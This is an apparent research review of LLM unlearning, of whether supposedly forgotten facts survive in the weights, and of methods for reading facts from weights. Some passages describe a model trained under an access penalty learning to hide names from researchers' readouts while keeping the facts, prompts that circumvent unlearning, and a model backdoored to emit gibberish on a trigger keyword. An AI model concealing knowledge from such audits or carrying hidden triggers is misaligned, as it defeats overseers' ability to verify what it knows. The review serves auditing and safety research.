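*Unlearning* is training or other processing meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain information. Retraining from scratch on filtered text would achieve this, but it is usually too expensive. *K-Bench* (2026) divides the cheaper methods into two families. Inference-time methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, so a search of the weights should find exactly what it found before. Weight-based methods train the model further. The simplest one, gradient ascent, is ordinary training in reverse, because it changes the weights to make the unwanted text *less* probable. Gradient difference adds a second term to protect everything else:

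total loss = −(loss on text to forget) + (loss on text to keep)

Other weight-based methods train the model to reply that it doesn't know. A method called RMU pushes the hidden states for unwanted text in a random direction. Any of these methods could succeed by changing how the model uses a fact, without changing the weights that store it.

### Concept vectors before and after unlearning

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, checked the weights directly by looking for *concept vectors*, which are MLP output vectors whose vocabulary projections point to one specific concept. Llama 2 7B has 352,256 output vectors. The researchers discarded 30% in each layer using a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector fit a single topic, and reviewed the best by hand. One vector in layer 20, for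 example, promotes "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Row" and "wand".

They then tested whether the model uses these vectors. They added random noise to one vector, left all other weights unchanged, and asked the model questions about that vector's concept and about five other concepts. They kept a vector only if the noise substantially changed the answers about its own concept and had little effect on the others. This removed 19% of the 130 candidates in Llama 2 and 27% of the 245 in a second model, OLMo 7B.

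For the remaining 285 vectors, they compared the model before and after unlearning. These are some of the results for Llama 2:

| Method | Overlap of the vector's top tokens | Similarity of answers about the concept | Similarity of answers about other concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Training on preferences (DPO) | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
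| Editing four MLP layers (MEMIT) | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Damaging only the concept vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

The overlap is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. A value of 0.988 means that about 199 of the top 200 tokens stayed the same. The answer scores (BLEU) measure shared word sequences, with 1 for answers identical to the original ones. After gradient difference, projecting the Harry Potter vector would give almost the same tokens as before, although the model's answers about Harry Potter had changed almost completely. This test doesn't cover gate vectors, so it doesn't show whether DESCRIBE would still list the neuron.

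Answers about other concepts changed nearly as much, so much of the effect is general damage rather than forgetting. Damaging the concept vector was far more selective, but it left answers about the concept fairly similar to the originals, so other weights must also contribute to those answers.

Unlearning does change how strongly the model activates these neurons. For ten concepts in Llama 2, the average activation was 2.50 originally, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Most prompts designed to get around the unlearning raised the activation again. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which unlearning likewise changed the activations of MLP neurons in the final layers but not their output vectors. After gradient difference, the concept vectors in Llama 2 still contributed about 86% as much as before. This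 drop is too small to explain the change in the answers, so the training must also have altered other parts of the model.

The concept vectors also give an incomplete picture of which facts a model stores, because the researchers chose concepts with unusually clear vectors and searched only MLP layers. A vector that promotes "Harry" and "Row" indicates a topic, but not a specific fact such as who wrote the Harry Potter books. To find out whether particular facts survive unlearning, we need to test whether we can bring them back into the model's answers.

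### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the final weights should look just as they would if the training text had given 1949. In the notation of information theory, with Y for the answer and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, the condition is

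I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In other words, the weights contain no information about the answer. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so the researchers use an indirect test:

1. Take a set of independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events, and divide it into groups T and V.
2. Apply unlearning to both groups.
3. Retrain the model on T.
4. Test it on V.

If unlearning only taught the model to withhold this kind of fact, retraining on T may undo the habit for V as well. If the facts in V are gone, T should not help, because knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal the year of another. The result is a ratio:

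recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 multiple-choice questions in T and 157 in V. The facts came from 20th-century history, exams in various subjects, and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The researchers tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced the model's accuracy on other knowledge by no more than 5%. For facts learned in the model's original training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%.

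The ratio slightly overstates the recovery because guessing among four options gives 25%. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model scores 70.4% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88%. Subtracting 25 points from each score leaves 45.4 out of 55, or 83%. Even so, most of the facts that seemed gone must still have been in the weights, provided the retraining did not teach them.

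### Whether retraining teaches the facts again

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that retraining can raise a model's test scores without recovering stored knowledge. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before the test questions, all about invented authors, were written. After fine-tuning on 100 to 500 of these questions, the model did significantly better on held-out ones, although it could not have known any of the answers. The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations in the questions. For instance, a model might learn what a correct option tends to look like. They also found that recovery depends on whether the retraining uses the same format as the unlearning, so a single recovery figure isn't enough to establish how much knowledge a model has kept.

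To control for this problem, Deeb and Roger included a set of random names paired with random birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of the pairs, retrained it on T and tested it on V. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing, so retraining on some of these facts teaches the model very little about the others.

However, recovery was weakest for the birth years, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning. The recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two unlearning methods, close to what guessing would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model more superficially than its original training does, which makes the changes easier to reverse. The control therefore doesn't directly rule out reteaching for the historical and exam facts, where recovery was highest. For those, we have to rely on the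 argument that the facts are independent.

A further experiment with birth years gives clearer evidence that retraining can bring out facts that are still in the weights. The researchers taught the model the facts by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Unlearning therefore did not change the weights that had learned the facts. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birth years brought it back to 83%, far above the 31.2% of the model that had never learned the facts.

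A low recovery rate is harder to interpret, because if the model suppresses each fact in a different way, training it on the facts in T may not help recover those in V.

### Whether newer methods remove the trace

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, compared 398 publicly released models that had undergone unlearning, covering eight methods. All the models had been fine-tuned on facts about invented authors, and a reference model was trained without the authors to be forgotten. The researchers asked each model questions that referred to an author without giving the name, and selected the cases in which the model did not produce it. They then projected hidden states from the model's middle and later layers onto the vocabulary, after estimating how the remaining layers would transform them, and checked whether part of the name was among the top ten tokens.

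If A is the share of questions for which the name appears in this way, the score is

access = (A of unlearned model − A of reference model) ÷ (A of original model − A of reference model)

A score of 1 means that the names are as readable as before unlearning, and 0 means that they are no more readable than in a model that never learned them. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above the reference level. Models trained to reply that they don't know had a median of 1.00, while those trained with a method called NPO had a median of 0.00. Scores also differed widely between models trained with the same method but different settings.

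The researchers next retrained a subset of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. They retrained the reference model in the same way as a direct control for reteaching. Models with higher access scores recovered more facts than the reference model (a rank correlation of 0.35) and needed fewer training steps (−0.70). Among models that had passed the usual tests of forgetting, the correlation with recovery was only 0.18. The scores also did not predict which facts would return. The main version scored 0.504 at distinguishing facts that came back from facts that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. A reading that gives some indication of how well a model has forgotten a set of facts may therefore be useless for checking a single fact.

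Song and colleagues also tried to use the score as a training target. In this table, the depth score comes from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* and runs from shallow to deep deletion, based on what happens when researchers copy hidden states between models:

| Model | Access score | Depth score | Facts that returned after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
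| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| No penalty on access | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Strong penalty on access | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |

The penalty made the names harder to read, but more of the facts could be recovered. The model evidently learned to keep the names out of the researchers' readings without losing the facts. The first four rows are more encouraging because they show that the same method can leave most of the facts recoverable or almost none, depending on its settings. But the models had learned all these facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts from a model's original training are harder to remove. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that models with more residual information in their hidden states were more vulnerable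 to attempts to recover it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model keeps an ability after being trained to behave like a model that never had it. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on texts in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they next trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore behave almost identically even when one retains knowledge that the other never had.

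This result suggests a better way to unlearn: suppress the ability first and then train a fresh network to imitate the suppressed model. In some cases the new network resisted relearning almost as well as one trained on filtered text. To save computation, the researchers also tried damaging the existing weights instead of starting again:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

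Here α controls how much of the old model remains, and β controls the amount of noise. The damaged network then learns to imitate the suppressed model. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered text while using 60–80% of the computation. The most detailed evidence is about a language and arithmetic, so it doesn't show what happens to individual facts.

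### Training a model to describe its own changes

When fine-tuning adds information, the *weight update* is the new weights minus the old ones:

Δθ = θ after − θ before

Researchers often restrict an update to a low-rank adapter, which expresses the change to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, a full update has 16 million numbers, while the smallest adapter, of rank 1, has 8,000. Although an adapter is much smaller than the model, its numbers are no easier to understand than the model's.

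In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They first fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each on a known topic. They then applied the adapter to these copies and trained it to produce the right topic in answer to one fixed question, "What topic were you trained on?" In the first experiment, each copy brought up its topic only when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and held back 100, each with a different topic.

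A language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average grade was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the fine-tuned model answered the question without it. The adapter did about as well as a method that asked each model 20 questions together with its secret code. That method also confirmed that the models had the behaviour. But adapters trained to report the secret codes failed on all 100 held-out updates for each of five models.

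The second experiment is closer to reading facts. The researchers fine-tuned each copy on 100 news stories about an invented event, leaving out the headline, and trained the adapter to answer "What news headline have you been trained on?" Its answers scored an average of 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B. As a behavioural comparison, they had each fine-tuned model write a story and another model summarise it as a headline. The adapter did better, partly because the generated stories contained details that did not belong in the headline.

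These high scores apply only to the kind of update an adapter was trained on. With Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on news updates, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics. The questions also indicate what sort of answer to expect, but not the answer itself.

### The Imprint Reader

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, used a much more varied set of updates and a less specific question. They tried to read individual facts and habits of response from updates to Qwen3-14B. For the facts, a language model extracted statements from eight science, general-knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and wrote eight question-and-answer versions of each. They then fine-tuned a temporary copy of Qwen3-14B on one fact at a time and saved the update. They kept only facts that the model could answer only after this training, so a failed reading can't mean that the model never learned the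 fact. They made the updates for habits in the same way, using examples of one habit at a time, and checked that each update had produced the habit.

The Reader starts as another copy of Qwen3-14B. In each step of its training, the researchers

1. add a saved update to the Reader's weights;
2. ask a general question, such as a request to summarise the change in its knowledge;
3. measure how improbable the correct description is as an answer;
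4. remove the update and adjust the Reader to make that description more probable.

The quantity to minimise is

loss = −log p(k | m, θ_R + Δθ_k)

where k is the correct description, m the question, θ_R the Reader's weights and Δθ_k the saved update. Only θ_R changes. If the updates could change too, the training might write the answers into them in a form that is easier to read. The researchers choose m at random from 224 prompts, independently of k, so the question gives no hint about the fact.

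Chen and colleagues trained the Reader on 8,592 facts and the same number of behaviours. A quarter of each training batch consisted of controls, half with no update and half with random noise, and the expected reply to both was that the Reader found nothing. The researchers included these controls because earlier readers readily produced false descriptions of updates that contained no information. The Reader soon learned the expected reply during training, but this doesn't show how often it produces false facts when it answers freely about new updates.

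For the final test, the researchers held back 100 facts and 100 behaviours. The Reader gave 100 answers for each update, and another language model checked them against the correct description. To be correct, an answer about a fact had to include the subject, the relation and the value. The Reader gave at least one correct answer for 16% of the behaviours and 2% of the facts.

Only two of the 100 facts passed, whereas about 63 would have passed if each answer had just a 1% chance of being correct. Even for those two, someone who didn't already know the fact would have to pick out the correct answer from 100. Goel and colleagues' scores look far better, but they aren't directly comparable because they measure similarity on a five-point scale, for updates that all follow one pattern.

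A second check gives better evidence that the Reader takes information from the updates. The researchers kept the question and the correct description the same and measured the probability the Reader assigned to the description with the matching update, with an update for another item of the same type, and with no update. The loss per token with the matching update was 0.223 lower than with no update and 0.126 lower than with the other item's update. For a description of 20 tokens, the 0.126 difference makes the correct description about 12 times as probable (e^(20 × 0.126) ≈ 12). However, the other item's update also reduced the loss by 0.097 compared with no update, so over 40% of the gain does not depend on the particular item. The averages also combine facts and behaviours, so the size of the effect for facts alone is unclear.

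The researchers also used the Reader to edit the original model, Qwen3-14B. They calculated which weights affected the probability of a description, such as one saying the model had learned to refuse unsafe requests, and set a small share of those weights to zero. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 57.9% to 64.1%. The same procedure without the trained Reader did not reliably produce the intended changes. This suggests the Reader has learned something about how weights relate to behaviour, but the experiment didn't test whether its descriptions of facts are correct.

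Both methods still use prompts. Goel and colleagues ask the altered model a fixed question with an extra adapter in place, and Chen and colleagues ask a separately trained Reader a general question with the update added to it. In both cases, a model generates the answer rather than looking it up. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter interprets the changed weights themselves or the hidden states those weights produce when the model runs. They also leave open whether such an adapter could describe what the base model learned in its original training, since both studies tested only changes made afterwards.

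## Validity: testing a lookup against behaviour

The Imprint Reader was tested on updates that each contained one known fact, so its misses could be counted. Nobody has a list of the facts stored in an ordinary pretrained model's weights. The model's answers are the nearest substitute, but a mismatch between a lookup and an answer can mean either that the lookup is wrong or that the model has stored the fact and failed to recall it. Counting matches doesn't separate these cases, so a proper test needs extra steps.

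### The test procedure

1. Fix the claim. A report of "capital → Paris" for France can mean that the model will answer "Paris" to a particular question, or only that its weights store the link. If the model answers "Lyon", the report has failed as a prediction but may still be right about storage.
2. Choose facts that nobody used to build the lookup. *LARQL* takes some of its relation labels from a probe, for example, and testing it on the facts in that probe would be circular. The same goes for facts that helped someone choose a cut-off.
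3. Add false associations of the same type and similar popularity. Without them, a lookup that lists every famous city under every country would seem to find all the capitals.
4. Ask the model for each fact in several request forms and in both directions. One form can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with storage. Each direction needs its own score, since a model can learn to get from France to Paris without learning the way back.
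5. Score the agreement between lookup and model, and compare it with what chance would produce.
6. Retest the disagreements with new request forms, passages that resemble training text, and time to reason. Give the same retest to the facts that the lookup did not report and the model did not answer.
7. Switch off the weights that the lookup names and see whether the answer suffers more than when other weights are off. Elhelo and Geva did this for whole relations, but a lookup of single facts needs it fact by fact.

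The requests should include both multiple-choice and open questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that recall and recognition of facts emerge at different points in a model's training, so a model may answer a question about a fact correctly in one format but not the other.

### A worked example

Suppose we test a lookup on 1,000 true facts. All the numbers in this example are invented. The lookup reports 400 of the facts, the model answers 500 correctly, and 300 facts are in both groups:

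| | Model answers | Model does not answer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup reports | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Lookup does not report | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of reported facts that the model answers, and recall (in the statistical sense) is the share of answered facts that the lookup reports:

precision = 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75

recall = 300 ÷ 500 = 0.60

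The lookup and the model agree on the 300 facts that both produce and the 400 that neither does, so agreement is 700 ÷ 1,000 = 0.70. This sounds better than it is. If the lookup had picked its 400 facts at random, about 200 of them would have been among the answered facts, and about 300 of the 600 it left out would have been among the unanswered ones. That would already give an agreement of 0.50. Cohen's kappa measures how far the lookup gets from chance towards perfect agreement:

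kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

If the claim was that the lookup predicts answers, no further testing is needed. One report in four is wrong because the model failed questions that the lookup predicted it would answer, and a later retest can't change that.

If the claim is about storage, the model's answers are an imperfect standard for testing it. Medical laboratories face the same problem when they compare a new test with an older one that also makes mistakes. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (2024) recommends the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" in such cases, because "sensitivity" and "specificity" could mislead readers when there is no reliable standard. We should likewise read precision and recall here as measures of agreement between the lookup and the model's answers. The 100 facts that the lookup reports but the model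 doesn't give in its answers may be errors, or they may be the hidden facts that an auditor hopes to find.

### Retesting what the model did not answer

We now retest all 500 unanswered facts, and the model recovers 140 of them:

| | Answered at first | Recovered | Never answered | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup reports | 300 | 60 | 40 | 400 |
| Lookup does not report | 200 | 80 | 320 | 600 |

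In the retest, the model recovers 60% of the unanswered facts that the lookup had reported and 20% of those it had not. If the lookup carried no information about facts that the model stores but fails to recall, we would expect the same rate in both groups, 140 ÷ 500 or 28%. The model would then recover about 28 of the 100 reported facts instead of 60. Chance would almost never produce such a gap in groups this large. The lookup was run before the retest, so it identified facts that the model could produce but had not yet produced.

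Another possible explanation is that the lookup is more likely to report well-known facts, which the retest also recovers more easily. In the extreme case, all 100 reported facts are popular, all 400 unreported ones are rare, and the model recovers 60% of popular facts and 20% of rare ones regardless of the lookup result. This would produce the same table. We therefore need to compare reported and unreported facts of similar popularity. We should also check how easy the answers are to guess or infer.

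Counting the recovered facts as answers changes the scores:

precision = 360 ÷ 400 = 0.90

recall = 360 ÷ 640 = 0.56

Precision rises because most of the disputed reports are correct, but recall falls because the retest also finds 80 facts that the lookup missed.

It would be tempting to retest only the 100 reported facts, since they are the ones in dispute and this takes a fifth of the work. Here is what we would conclude:

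| Measure | Before retesting | All unanswered facts retested | Only reported facts retested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Agreement | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The shortcut makes the lookup look better on every measure, although its recall, agreement and kappa actually fell slightly. Each recovered fact turns a disagreement into an agreement, and the shortcut skips the cases where a retest could turn an agreement into a disagreement. Even for a lookup that picks 400 facts at random, precision would rise from 0.50 to 0.64 and recall from 0.40 to 0.46. The shortcut would also leave us without a recovery rate for unreported facts, so we couldn't tell whether 60% was high.

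Medical statisticians call this kind of procedure discrepant resolution. Laboratories run a third test on the samples where two tests disagree and treat its result as the truth. The US Food and Drug Administration pays special attention to the resulting problems in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. A 2026 evaluation of a test for respiratory infections, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, shows how to avoid them. The new test and the established one disagreed on 86 results, and a third test agreed with the new one on 55 of these. The researchers reported this but did not change any results, partly because they had used the third test only on disagreements.

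If retesting every case is impractical, a random sample of the cases where the lookup and the model agree is enough. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* gives the statistics for this design. In our example, we could retest 100 of the 400 facts that the lookup did not report and the model did not answer. If the model recovered 20 of them, we would estimate that it could recover about 80 of the 400, with an uncertainty range of roughly 50 to 110.

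### Adding false associations

So far, every association in the example has been true, so a lookup that reported all 1,000 would have perfect recall and, after the retest, a precision of 0.64. To test for this, we add 1,000 false associations, such as "capital → Lyon" for France. The lookup reports 40% of the true associations and 5% of the false ones, so it isn't just listing everything.

The model also has to answer questions about those 50. If it names Lyon in reply to at least one request, the lookup correctly found a false belief. Otherwise, we provisionally count the lookup's report as an error.

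The choice of false associations affects the result. If they were all like "the capital of France is Santiago", a lookup could reject them just by detecting which words tend to occur with "France". Lyon is a harder and fairer control because it is a French city. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, every invented country had another country's capital. This suggests a further control, in which two models learn the same names in different pairings, so that what is true for one is false for the other.

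A lookup with a 5% error rate could be useful for checking a suspected fact but useless for discovering an unknown one. Our test has as many false associations as true ones, so 400 of the 450 reports are true. But a search for the capital of France among 2,000 cities would return about 100 wrong cities and have a 40% chance of including Paris.

### The facts that never come back

The lookup returns 40 facts that the model never produces, even on the retest. In each case, the model may store the fact but produce it only in response to a prompt nobody tried, or the lookup may be wrong.

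We can use the false associations to estimate roughly how many reports reflect something in the weights. The model never gives 360 of the true facts as answers. If it had stored none of them, and the lookup treated them like false associations, we would expect the lookup to report 5% of them, or 18. The lookup reports 40, so something in the weights probably accounts for about 22 or more. But this could be a general association between two names that often occur together, rather than the specific relation reported. We also can't tell from this estimate which of the 40 reports are wrong.

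Planted facts can help test whether the lookup detects storage. We can invent facts, train the model on a random half, and run the lookup on all of them. A lookup that detects storage should report more of the trained facts than the untrained ones, even among facts that the model fails to give when asked. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026) has a suitable design for testing the model's answers. It uses four sets of 50 requests: statements of planted facts to complete, questions about the same facts in a form that training never used, and the same two kinds of request about invented entities that the model never learned. The requests about unlearned entities show how often the model would give the expected answer without having learned the fact.

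A model can keep a trace of a planted fact after it stops answering questions about it correctly. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact after another and tracked the log-probability the model gave to a statement of each. Some facts learned from repeated statements later produced no correct answers to any of the test questions, but their statements kept about 69% of the log-probability gained when the model first learned them. In 68.8% of the failed answers, the model gave the newest fact it had learned instead. A lookup that reported the older facts would have been right, but a test based only on questions would have counted those reports as errors.

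Ablation is harder to use on the 40 facts because the model already answers them incorrectly, but we can still measure the correct answer's probability. Suppose switching off the neuron that the lookup finds reduces the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" from 2% to 0.5%. Suppose also that the probabilities of other countries' capitals stay the same, and that switching off random neurons has no such effect. Then the neuron supports this particular answer, but too weakly for the model to give it.

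If the probability doesn't change, we learn less, because another part of the model may hold a copy of the fact. We can compare the 40 with the 360 reported facts that the model does produce. If ablation weakens most of the 360 answers but hardly any of the 40, most of the 40 are probably false lookups.

### Can anyone refute "stored but never retrievable"?

A defender of the lookup could still insist that the model has stored all 40 facts but that no request will ever bring them out. More failed requests can't refute this, since they are what we would expect if it were true. Even the weaker claim that *some* request would work can't be refuted by any finite number of failures. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has a version of this problem, because their tests may have missed some facts that the model had encoded, which they then classed as inferred.

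Failures can refute more limited claims. If n requests drawn at random from a defined collection all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of the collection would succeed, which is 1% after 300 failures. We could then reject the claim that the fact is easy to retrieve with requests of this kind. We would still know nothing about requests outside the collection, such as the exact sentence that preceded the fact in the training text.

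Stronger retrieval methods reach more facts, but they can also introduce the answer themselves. In copyright law, people disagree about whether a model contains a text that only certain prompts bring out. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that dependence on the prompt shows only that the information isn't equally decodable under all conditions, not that the extraction procedure supplied it. This is a good reply to the claim that prompt dependence proves absence, but it doesn't rule out that some procedures do supply the answer. We can check a procedure by applying it to a similar model that never learned the fact, as Song and colleagues did with retraining.

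We can test the claim that a model stores a fact it can't state if the claim predicts something other than the model's answers. Suppose we invent 100 countries with two possible capitals each, choose one of each pair at random for the training text, and then find that the trained model can't name any of the capitals. We use the lookup to choose between the two candidates for each country. Guessing would get about 50 right. If the lookup gets 70 right, the weights almost certainly contain information that we failed to elicit by asking. We have good reason to reject the claim that this lookup detects such facts if it gets only 50 right, though another method might succeed.

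We can refute the claim that a lookup finds hidden facts if we test the lookup on many facts whose history we know. This doesn't let us refute the bare claim that a particular fact is stored somewhere in the weights but will never show up in the model's behaviour. If that claim also implies no difference from a model that never learned the fact, no effect from switching off weights and no faster relearning, we have no way to test it.

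### Changing the weights but not the function

We can also test a lookup without finding the right prompt, by changing the network's weights in a way that leaves all its outputs the same and then repeating the lookup. If the result changes, the lookup depended on something that doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, applied this check to programs that identify an image from the weights of a small network. Each network stores one image. Given the coordinates x of a point, it returns a number that indicates whether the point is inside a shape:

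f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂ ReLU(w₂·x + b₂) + … + c

Each neuron contributes one term to a sum, so *reordering* the neurons doesn't change the total. *Rescaling* multiplies a neuron's w and b by a positive number and divides its v by the same number. For example, if w = 2, b = 1, v = 3 and x is the single number 1, the neuron contributes 3 × ReLU(2 + 1) = 9. Multiplying w and b by 4 and dividing v by 4 gives 0.75 × ReLU(8 + 4) = 9. If the sum inside ReLU is negative, the neuron contributes 0 before and after rescaling. So networks with very different weights can store exactly the same image.

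There were six shapes, so guessing would get about 17%. These are the results of three readers on 120 test networks:

| Reader | Original weights | Reordered and rescaled | Answers that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained reader that ignores neuron order | 96.7% | 20.0% | 80.8% |
| Same design, with neurons brought to a standard scale first | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Reader that runs the network at 81 points | 100% | 100% | 0% |

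The first of these readers had come to rely on the scale of the neurons, which is a by-product of how the networks were trained and has no effect on the image. Tests on the original weights would not have revealed this.

Cha and colleagues also gave the weights of 60 such networks to language models as text, with six shapes to choose from. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose correctly for only 11 of the 60 networks, about what guessing would produce. When the researchers replaced the weights with the name of the shape, it chose correctly in 58 cases. It therefore understood the task and the answer format but could not interpret the weights. (The version with the name was also much shorter, so the length of the input may have contributed.)

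Stronger models did far better. GPT-6 Astra identified 88.3% of the shapes from the original weights and 81.1% after reordering and rescaling. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 86.7% and 79.4%. The drops are probably real, but these models also sometimes answer differently when given the same input twice. Astra's answers differed in 13.3% of such repeats, and in 15.7% of pairs with one original and one changed input. A formal test of whether the weight change affected the distribution of answers was inconclusive for both models. Anyone who audits a language model this way has to repeat both versions of the input, or ordinary variation will look like sensitivity to the weights.

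A reading can be stable but uninformative. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B passed the stability test perfectly because it gave the same letter for every network. A reader can also miss information that its input contains. In a test with handwritten digits, a trained reader identified 38.7% of the digits from every neuron's activations at a grid of points and all the output weights. A similar reader identified 81.5% when the researchers first combined the same numbers using the network's own formula.

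The idea carries over to lookups in language models. MAPS multiplies a head's value and output matrices together, so changes to the two matrices that leave their product the same can't affect its table. DESCRIBE is more vulnerable. In a gated layer, we can reverse the signs of a neuron's second input vector u and its output vector v:

f(g·x)(u·x)v = f(g·x)(−u·x)(−v)

The model's answers stay exactly the same, and so does the gate score that DESCRIBE uses to rank the neuron. But the top token of −v is the one that v pushes down most. If the neuron had appeared as "capital → Paris", the lookup would now show a different token instead of "Paris".

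### Correct statistics and borrowed meanings

A reader can get real information from weights and still be wrong about what it means. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, each with about 125,000 parameters. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks, and the prompt didn't name the images or the classes.

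Claude was good at local calculations. It used stored averages to work out that some networks had stopped training after three steps. These averages start at 1 and, by default, keep 90% of their previous value at each step, so values near 0.9³, or 0.729, pointed to three steps. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it also found two groups of outputs in the last layer, the vehicles and the animals.

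Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one network, moving the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing the classifier's accuracy. Claude found the group at its new positions, so it had read the weights. But it named the classes according to CIFAR-10's usual order and misidentified all nine pairs that it interpreted, for example mistaking automobile and truck for deer and horse.

Claude also tended to identify familiar datasets where there were none. It identified a satellite image classifier that was 99.57% accurate as a classifier of animal photographs, and stated 70% confidence. One of the classifier's features responded most strongly to trees and favoured the output for trees, but Claude labelled that output "frog".

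These results come from one model and mostly from single runs. Ahmed didn't ask Claude to calculate a network's output for a given image, which would have tested more directly whether it can follow a computation through all the layers. The renumbering test is still convincing because it kept the structure in the weights and removed only the usual names. A lookup for facts needs a similar test. A reader that sees a neuron linking "France" to "Paris" and calls the relation "capital" may have supplied that word from its own knowledge. Planting facts that contradict common knowledge would expose this.

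Trained readers can take shortcuts too. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to predict a small transformer's output from its weights. An early version relied on its other input and never learned to process the weight matrices. After the researchers changed the training and split the computation into steps, the reader reached 99.0% accuracy on transformers it had not seen.

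In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested how well general-purpose models can read a small network's weights. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each correctly named the network's game in 12 of 12 cases, but fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. Much of this information was in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the board. With games that the researchers had designed or trained themselves, Astra recovered where things were but usually not how the game worked. For example, it identified Whac-A-Mole from the nine holes but described the player as catching moles by stepping on them instead of hitting them.

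The same study includes an unusually strict comparison between a reading and a network's behaviour. Astra and Claude each translated a network that plays Breakout into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But Astra itself had written the network as a compact set of rules, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero, and networks that learn from data rarely have such a simple structure.

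With language models, the readings were much shallower. Goworek and colleagues trained two small models and poisoned one of them to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Astra picked out the poisoned model from the weights in all 10 runs. When the poisoning came from extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword. In the first set of runs, it mistook rare tokens whose embeddings had changed for the keyword. Those changes probably came from the gibberish the model had learned to write.
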